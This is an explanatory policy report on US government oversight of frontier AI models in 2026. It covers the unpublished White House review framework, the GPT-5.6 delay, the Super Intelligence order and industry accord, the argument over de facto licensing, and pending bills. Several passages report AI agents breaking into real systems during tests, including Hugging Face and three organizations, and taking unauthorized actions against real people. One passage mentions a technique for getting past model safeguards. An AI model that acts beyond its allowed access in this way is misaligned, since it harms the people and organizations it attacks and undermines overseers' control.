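OpenAI said it agreed because the limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks," and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The wording suggests that OpenAI expected refusing to delay release more than cooperating would. It doesn't show whether the company feared a formal restriction, a longer argument with officials, or just bad relations with the government, a large customer.

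### Why the framework is not public

On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published the next day, reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be correct if the companies commented on an early version and officials finished the text without them.

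The White House went through the framework with companies at staff-level meetings on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies among the attendees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, also lists Google and reports that the companies agreed to the proposed arrangement. But Forlini described the text as a draft and could not establish whether it was final. Agreeing at a staff meeting is also a weaker commitment than signing, and it's unclear whether any company has formally joined.

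The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The official who had announced the framework's completion gave Axios the fullest explanation, which was that the White House would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. This hardly explains the decision to withhold the framework. The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but it does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it.

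A better argument for secrecy than the official's is that a detailed account of how the government stores and tests unreleased models would help anyone trying to steal them. Companies also may not want competitors to learn about their security. Neither concern would justify hiding how long a review can last or how officials choose trusted partners.

Twenty-eight organizations made a similar distinction in a September 9 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions of the framework, but called for it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies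 could entrench those companies, and said that Congress needed to see it before writing a law on the same subject.

Several senators had already written to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, as Semafor's Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The act lets agencies withhold properly classified records, but if the framework is unclassified, as the official implied, the government will need another ground for refusing, such as protecting companies' trade secrets or its own internal deliberations.

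The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wrote about it again on the legal site Lawfare.

### What companies say is in it

People briefed at the August meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) about the framework, a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

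The reported definition doesn't match the order, under which coverage depends on a classified threshold of cyber capability. "National security risks" is wider than that threshold because it could include help with biological weapons, while "closed-source" is narrower because it excludes any model with published weights, however good it is at hacking. The sources may have been summarizing loosely, or the framework may use the NSA's threshold as one test among several.

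Reported details of the review are as follows:

- Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before its release.
- Officials prefer a version as close to launch as possible, not an early one.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, so no single office is in charge.
- "Employees" have limited access to the model during the review.

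The preference for nearly finished models means that testers see what the public will see, including the final safeguards, and don't spend time on problems that the developer was going to fix anyway. But it also means that the developer has less work left to do while the government tests the model, so more of the 30 days delays the release.

The limit on employees is ambiguous. Nolan reads it as applying to the developer's own staff, who might be unable to use their company's best model for a month. That would be a significant restriction, since AI companies use unreleased models to write code and do research. It would also address a gap in many proposals for regulating AI, which apply only when a company releases a model to customers. However, the order told agencies to write rules on insider risk for the government's access, so the limit may instead apply to federal employees.

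### Questions the framework leaves open

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who chooses which organizations get early access, how a developer can contest a decision and what officials will tell the public. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks which models are covered, and asks who has access to the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

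De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. She points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could publish a computation threshold or a list of worrying capabilities as a first screen, and keep the detailed tests classified. This seems workable, because an adversary would learn little from knowing that the government reviews models able to carry out cyberattacks without human help.

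The only reported time limit is thirty days. De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it runs out. She proposes that the model be free for release by default when the time expires, and that officials who want to restrict it further must identify a legal power and give written reasons. Release is already the legal default because the order never forbids it. Her proposal would add a commitment from officials not to ask for more time informally, as they did to delay GPT-5.6.

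De Mooy thinks the list of organizations with early access may be the most important part of the process. She counted roughly 100 approved organizations in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that under secret rules the public might not find out if it did.

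Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, and neither the European Union nor Britain would comment. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. In July, it found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's model, had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, Nolan reports. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. The United States would lose useful findings if it excluded the institute from early testing.

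A developer that disagreed with officials would have no obvious way to appeal. De Mooy wants a written explanation and review by another government authority. The courts are unlikely to help, because a request to wait is not a final agency action. A company under an informal restriction may therefore find it harder to sue than one that has been formally refused.

De Mooy also proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. She cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

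### The record for later models

The table gives what is known about each model. "Not established" means it is unknown whether a review took place and what effect any review had on the release date.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Government review before release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Limited preview June 26, public July 9 | Yes, including tests by CAISI | 13 days from the planned open launch |
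| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | July | Google says it gave the government access | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced in September | Not established | Not established |
| Open-weight models | Various dates | Reportedly outside the framework, individual cases not established | Not established |

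Some evidence suggests that officials saw at least some of the September models before release. All three developers had testing agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic had promised expanded early access when it settled its dispute in June. Altman said in July that he expected the process to be "much smoother" for OpenAI's next model, so he evidently assumed there would be another review. None of this shows how long any review took or whether it changed a company's plans.

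Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether their exclusion helps them. They avoid a possible month's delay, which could help them catch up with the leading companies. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model. The framework reportedly also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. For security, the time before release matters most, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. The exclusion also covers Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though these companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American framework anyway.

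## September to December 2026: the Super Intelligence order and the industry accord

During the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Nolan reported in early August that more hacks by agents were coming to light. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Trump replied that the United States could not let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies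 to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### The order on terminology

On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

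The instruction covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, and agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or presidential orders. Executive Order 14409 therefore keeps its wording, including the reference to AI models in its no-licensing clause.

Trump's order uses "super intelligence" far more broadly than AI researchers, who usually mean a system more intelligent than people. Section 3 of the order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, adopts the definition of AI already in federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. An email spam filter therefore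 counts as super intelligence under the order. The order creates no separate category of powerful models for officials to review or restrict.

The order also places no duties on private companies and sets no penalty, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out. Trump has sometimes talked as if it bound them. On October 8, he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". In late November, he said the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. The SEC would probably need a full rulemaking to bind companies, and they might sue, arguing that the government was compelling speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Even a valid rule would change only the words in company documents, not which models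 a company may release.

### The draft definition

The part of the order most likely to matter later is its instruction to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to send Trump proposed legislation defining "super intelligence" within 60 days, by November 28. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and propose matching changes to other statutes.

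Neither Kratsios nor the White House appears to have published the draft or announced its delivery by December 4. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order does not require him to publish the draft.

Trump needs Congress to change the existing definition because it is part of a statute, and a president cannot rewrite a statute on his own. Congress enacted the definition on January 1, 2021, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to Counsel Stack. In Clinton v. City of New York (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel single provisions of enacted statutes.

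The order stays within this limit. It allows a later presidential action, "consistent with applicable law", to replace the definition, but that would only change how agencies apply the order. If Trump decided next year that "super intelligence" meant only systems better than human experts, agencies would have to change how they use the term, but a research program that Congress created for "artificial intelligence" would still cover the same projects.

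In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Wiley expects the proposal to affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws on federal AI research and NIST's standards work. These laws mostly fund and organize research, so redefining their subject would not give the government power to license models. It also would not have affected the restriction on Anthropic, which depended on the meaning of "technology" in export law. But Congress could use a definition limited to the most capable systems to set the scope of a law on frontier models.

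### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the heads of six companies also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the six as Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

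Each company committed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

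The accord also requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This wording closely matches the summer's incidents, in which models broke into systems during tests, and is the clearest sign that those incidents influenced the text. A rule that applied only at public release could have come too late to prevent them.

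The companies' July 2023 commitments to Biden had already included outside testing of individual models. The main additions are the board committee and the audit of a company's whole system of controls.

The auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer with weak controls that worked as designed could therefore pass. The accord does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four layers also do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings.

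Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors who agree on how to develop their products may be limiting competition. Plaintiffs have already sued, alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" AI development. A voluntary accord does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, though Congress could do so by statute.

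The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump's signature does not change this, because the accord is neither a statute nor an order to agencies, and Executive Order 14434 does not mention it. It would also be hard to enforce as a contract, since the government does not appear to have promised the companies anything in return. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

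But the signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Clayton, a corporate lawyer by background who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term, had been in his intelligence post for two months. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

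The force has 120 days, until February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government. Trump announced the force in a social media post quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He does not appear to have signed an executive order creating it, and the White House had released little detail by mid-October. Most of what is known about its work comes from press reports of an internal charter.

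According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the force will leave companies mainly responsible for managing risk. It will recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", and the administration may extend its work or move it to a permanent agency. The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would not be a license, and it would somewhat resemble the reporting requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

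Trump doesn't need a statute to have officials meet, consult people and write a report, but no statute gives the force power over private companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized the force for lacking authorization from Congress. Its members still have the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue a company for deceiving consumers whether or not the force recommends it. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general power to regulate AI developers.

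### The milestones of December 3

The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some after members of the force met representatives of the six companies on December 3. The table combines details from a Reuters report carried by CNA with Sputnik's longer quotations from the same statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
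| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls that monitor models |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by December 4. The board review is the weakest commitment, because a company that tries to hold the meeting and fails has still met it. The order of the steps is also a little awkward, since companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. By the end of the year, they only have to announce a roadmap for the technical controls, not finish them. A useful audit is therefore unlikely before February 2027, and could come much later if a company's roadmap is slow.

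The White House also left it unclear whether the companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own. Shared standards would let outsiders compare companies, while a passing audit under separate standards might mean much less at one company than at another.

### Why an audit is not permission to release

Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a developer's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to enter outside systems, and the developer plans to release a new model in April. Under a licensing law, the developer could not legally release the model until it persuaded an official that it had solved the problem. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the monitoring. If the directors decide the repair can wait until June, the company can still release the model in April.

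The auditor in this example also depends on the company for its fee. An official who reviews license applications doesn't have that conflict, though officials have their own, such as political pressure. State law may eventually make auditors more reliable. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California created a process for validating AI auditors in October, according to Crowell & Moring.

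An auditor can return while a company trains, tests and updates its models, whereas an official who licenses a model's release reviews it once, before release. An audit would become part of a licensing system if the law banned release until the auditor was satisfied and an official had accepted the result. The accord contains no such condition, and bills in Congress that would require audits need not contain one either.

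### How the promise could gain legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it in public. The most direct route is consumer protection law, which lets the FTC and state attorneys general act against deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that an independent auditor checked its models but had never hired one, the claim would be easy to disprove. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because the company could argue that almost any controls qualified. The December milestones make the accord somewhat more enforceable because they replace some vague language with actions and dates.

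Arnold & Porter notes that the SEC could also bring a case if a public company departed so far from its commitment that its statements materially misled shareholders. This matters most for Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, which are publicly traded. Both federal routes depend on officials Trump chose, who may be reluctant to sue over an accord he negotiated. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs don't have that reason to hold back.

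Contracts could extend the accord to companies that never signed it. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to keep all four layers in place and share its audit results. If the developer failed, the bank could end the contract or sue for damages. Federal agencies could use similar terms when they buy AI services. A developer bound by such terms might demand the same controls from its own suppliers.

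The accord might also affect lawsuits over accidents. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and shut it down, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence. The court would then ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and courts often treat common industry practice as evidence of what that involves, though not as conclusive proof. The hospital could point out that the leading developers had called the accord's controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and written that every company training and deploying frontier models should have them. A developer that had not signed would face the same argument, which would be harder to answer if most of its competitors had already adopted the controls.

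## Whether the government now runs a licensing system in practice

The September accord left oversight to the companies, their auditors and their boards, which suggests that the government does not want to license models. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June and the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggest the opposite. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for government consent although no published rule requires it. The administration denies that it licenses models, and some observers see only a series of improvised interventions.

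### Three answers

The administration says that it has rejected licensing and that any review of models is voluntary. When critics called the restriction on Anthropic licensing by another name, White House spokesman Kush Desai did not address the charge. He said the administration was working with industry leaders to balance innovation with national security, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The official who said in July that GPT-5.6 needed no permission answered the charge more directly.

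On the day Trump signed the executive order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center, praised it for not pretending that "every model should need a federal permission slip". But in the same piece, ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he warned that a review process built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". The Commerce Department sent its letter ten days afterward, so his praise applies only to the order as written.

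David Sacks still opposed licensing in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted product liability instead of an approval regime to discipline AI companies. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised the accord for letting companies choose auditors whom the government has not licensed. But it complained that the accord leaves companies unsure when, why and with what tools the government may intervene. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the claim that review is simply voluntary.

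Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that a licensing system exists. He accepts that no single step created one, but says the steps together amount to one. In his account, Trump now controls what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reaches the same conclusion from just two events. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the restriction on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI created a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

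Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, says he predicted this when Trump signed the order. In late June, he complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get licensed. Ball now works at OpenAI, which had a stake in the dispute, though he says he was not expressing its views. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard to rely on. But Fable 5 was back online within a week and GPT-5.6 was public within two weeks, although officials had published no standard. They may have had a private one, or they may have judged each model individually.

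The R Street Institute called the June 12 letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". The term "preclearance" is imprecise, because preclearance comes before release and Fable 5 had already been public for three days. Insurance Journal (2026) reported as fact that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed. The critics come from different political camps, so partisanship alone doesn't explain their criticism. But they rely mostly on the same two episodes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

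Other writers say officials use their power case by case and have not built a system. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter issue from June 18, called this a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. Rozenshtein called the letter to Anthropic "standardless" and treated a licensing regime as something Congress might still create. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute, called the administration's approach volatile.

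An essay in Just Security, written before the letter, treats the June order as part of a wider pattern. It argues that the administration prefers broad discretion to formal rules, and governs by controlling access to things that companies need. The essay calls this the "Chokepoint State".

These writers describe a different problem from Conner's. A company facing unpredictable interventions may release most of its models freely and then suddenly lose one, whereas a company in a licensing system needs consent for every release. But none of these writers tries to prove that licensing does not exist, and the same Axios newsletter also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime.

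### Five cases compared

The table applies the four features of licensing to the main federal actions since 2023.

| Case | Forbidden by default? | Criteria for permission? | Official decision needed? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duty | No | No | No | For failing to report |
| 2026 voluntary framework | No | None in the order, only a classified threshold for coverage | On coverage, not on release | None in the order |
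| June 12 letter to Anthropic | Yes, for exports and foreign users | None published | Yes | Civil and criminal |
| GPT-5.6 delay | Not by law | None published | Not by law, but OpenAI waited for a green light | None stated |
| September accord | No | No, only standards for a company's own controls | No, a private auditor reports to the board | None in the accord |

The letter was a license requirement in the ordinary sense, though an arbitrary one because it included no criteria. Conner therefore concedes too much when he says that no single step created licensing. He is right only about the system as a whole, because the letter covered two models from one company and the last of its restrictions ended after 18 days.

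Conner also describes the 2023 order's rules for AI and cloud companies as small compared with what Trump has assembled. This is correct as far as control over releases is concerned. But Biden's reporting duty applied to every developer above a public threshold, so it was closer to a system than anything the Trump administration has published.

The GPT-5.6 delay is the hardest case. OpenAI did not legally need permission, as the White House official said, but it waited for approval anyway. That fits the definition of de facto licensing for this one model.

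### Whether the threat of an export order makes consent involuntary

Conner argues that the restriction on Anthropic is an implicit threat to every future frontier model. Two weeks after it, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 "under pressure from the Trump administration", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor. *License To Model*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, likewise says the threat of immediate export controls backs the voluntary framework. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, nearly made that threat openly when he told Congress about the "tools at our disposal".

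The law on applying export controls to AI is still unsettled, according to Tech Policy Press. But the threat of these controls can pressure even a developer that expects to win in court, because its product could be offline until the case is decided.

The threat would be weaker against a company that verified its users' citizenship, because the company could obey an export order and keep serving Americans, though it would still lose its foreign customers.

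Companies also have reasons to take part that don't depend on an export order. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that "the incentives do the coercing", because the classified benchmark and the government's role in choosing trusted partners attract developers. Another law firm's article on Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, adds that a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

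But companies that have an incentive to cooperate are not necessarily being coerced. The Just Security essay suggests that leading companies may want a partnership with the White House because it lends them the government's legitimacy and helps keep smaller competitors out. It quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. If OpenAI wanted compulsory testing, it is hard to argue that officials forced it to accept the tests of GPT-5.6. This argument is weaker for the delay, because Altman publicly objected to the government picking customers.

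Reddy accepts that a developer could decline the review and bet that the government would not escalate. The clearest test would be a developer releasing an obviously dangerous model without the review. If it suffered no consequences, the framework would look voluntary. Without such a test, the best evidence would be records showing whether anyone mentioned export controls in the talks with OpenAI. Conner wants Congress to hold hearings on both episodes. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so from January they will be able to subpoena those records.

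### Whether two cases make a system

In June, officials held back the newest models of two leading American developers within two weeks. The administration also has a permanent means of doing so again. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that it "builds significant institutional architecture", including the National Security Agency's benchmarks and the review before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement on Anthropic. In Conner's view, government approval became a formal practice when officials cleared GPT-5.6.

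The strongest argument against calling this a licensing system is that the two cases have little in common. The Commerce Department used a legal order against a model that was already public, while two White House offices made a request about a model that was not yet public. A licensing system would also treat similar models alike, but according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

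The officials involved did not seem to be following a common plan either. Axios reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Ball wrote that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. If so, the order can't have covered everything, since CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during its limited preview. But even a partial stop to its work during the crisis would mean that CAISI was not running a settled licensing process.

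Gartner, a technology research firm, told clients in June that the government's intervention against a model already in use probably wouldn't be the last, Axios reported. No second intervention had become public by early December. Just Security notes that the government does not publish is-informed letters, so there could have been others. A letter that took another popular model offline would be hard to hide, but one that led a company to limit foreign access to an unreleased model might go unnoticed.

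The public record shows that officials can hold back a frontier model and have done so twice, but not that they hold back every such model until someone in government agrees. Evidence about the releases from September onward could settle the question, because they came after the framework was in place. The government is running a licensing system in practice if the developers of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each waited for an official's approval. If they submitted their models for testing and then released them on their own schedules, the government is running a voluntary testing program to which it made two exceptions in June.

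### Whether secrecy counts for or against the charge

Critics usually count the unpublished framework as evidence of licensing. The Next Web, a technology news site, argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day preview create a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules, and that open-source developers largely missed the preview. According to Axios, the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, so a smaller developer may have to join the program to find out what it involves.

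Secrecy also makes the arrangement look less like ordinary licensing and more like what Axios calls a "shadow AI policy", in which a developer has to guess what particular officials want. But secrecy affects how good the process is more than whether it exists.

The framework's secrecy is weak evidence either way, and mainly prevents outsiders from checking either side's claims. If the framework lets a developer release its model after 30 days whatever the tests find, the administration could answer much of the criticism by publishing that provision. Its failure to do so counts slightly against it, although officials may be withholding the document for unrelated reasons.

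Publishing the framework would show what the written rules require when the 30 days run out or when a company declines, but it would not reveal informal pressure. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 more than a month before they finished the framework, so even a harmless text would not prove that they had stopped making such requests.

### Whether officials can use the power against disfavored firms

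Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration when the letter arrived. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to the R Street Institute. The institute says the technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Commerce Department left alone. It quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

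Critics worry about what officials could do next. Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. Because of Trump's order against "woke AI", Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Stout, who supported the June order, similarly feared that officials might pressure developers over lawful content and draw them into surveillance beyond what statutes allow. These are predictions, and neither author cites a case in which the review process has led to such a demand.

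There are good reasons to doubt that politics explains the Anthropic case. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI was on better terms with the government and had signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. That is hard to explain as part of a campaign against Anthropic.

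The courts give companies some protection too. In August, a federal judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over the supply chain label. But the ruling came six months after the Pentagon's threat, and few companies could keep their main product offline for that long.

Outsiders cannot tell whether officials punished Anthropic in June, because the technical evaluation behind the letter and any comparison the department made with GPT-5.5 are not public. But officials could use the power to punish a company, because they can single out one developer with little risk of court review. The R Street Institute adds that every later administration will inherit the same power.

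The risk of misuse matters to the design of any power over releases, but it does not show that a licensing system exists, since a president can also punish a company by canceling its contracts. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would make a politically motivated refusal easier to expose, but they wouldn't remove the risk, because officials would still make the decisions.

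### Whether a lawful version would be good

A person can believe that de facto licensing exists without opposing licensing in general. Conner objects to a president controlling releases alone, but thinks Congress may need to give the executive branch temporary power to restrict models. Ball accepts that the safety concerns behind the June interventions are serious, but two months earlier he had argued against even a lawful licensing regime.

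The main argument for a lawful licensing system is that developers set their own safety standards and can weaken them. ARI writes that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no existing law requires their safety practices to be adequate. It wants mandatory government standards, tests that models must pass before release, and a fair procedure for blocking models that pose substantial risks. A check before release can prevent harm that compensation could never repair, and is especially valuable for open models. A statute could also replace the government's current discretion with known rules. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must supply standards and a process. Conner would add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override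 a restriction.

The main arguments against licensing concern scope, political pressure and competition. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, doubts that one licensing body could deal with all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He expects both the industry and anti-AI groups to put pressure on it, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over something so fundamental. Stout argues that models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually, so a single release may add too little danger to justify reviewing each one. He also argues that reviews would delay releases and that only the richest companies could get through them. He cites the government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s as a warning that security rules can protect established companies and slow innovation. Instead of requiring approval of each model, Ball and Ramakrishnan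 would regulate the largest developers as companies, and Sacks would rely on liability.

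## Bills in Congress and the limits on a licensing statute

A president who wanted to license AI models nationally, or to regulate the largest developers as companies, would need an act of Congress. Unlike an executive order, a statute can create a new duty for developers, set fines and prison terms for breaking it, and fund a regulator to enforce it. A statute also stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, and it can override state law, which Trump's December 2025 order could challenge only through lawsuits and grant conditions.

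By December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it covers | Main duty | Power to stop a model | Penalty | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish risk plans, report incidents, undergo audits | Yes, by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Bars state rules on the same subjects |
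| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Transparency, incident reports, audits | None reported | Civil penalties | Three-year bar on state laws about AI development |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a very expensive model | Keep the ability to slow or shut down the model | Yes, after a serious incident | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not reported |
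| Senate draft (unpublished) | The most capable models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, for models judged unsafe | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | AI companies and high-risk systems | Get a federal charter | Yes, by refusing approval | Civil penalties | Allows stricter state laws |

### A charter for AI companies

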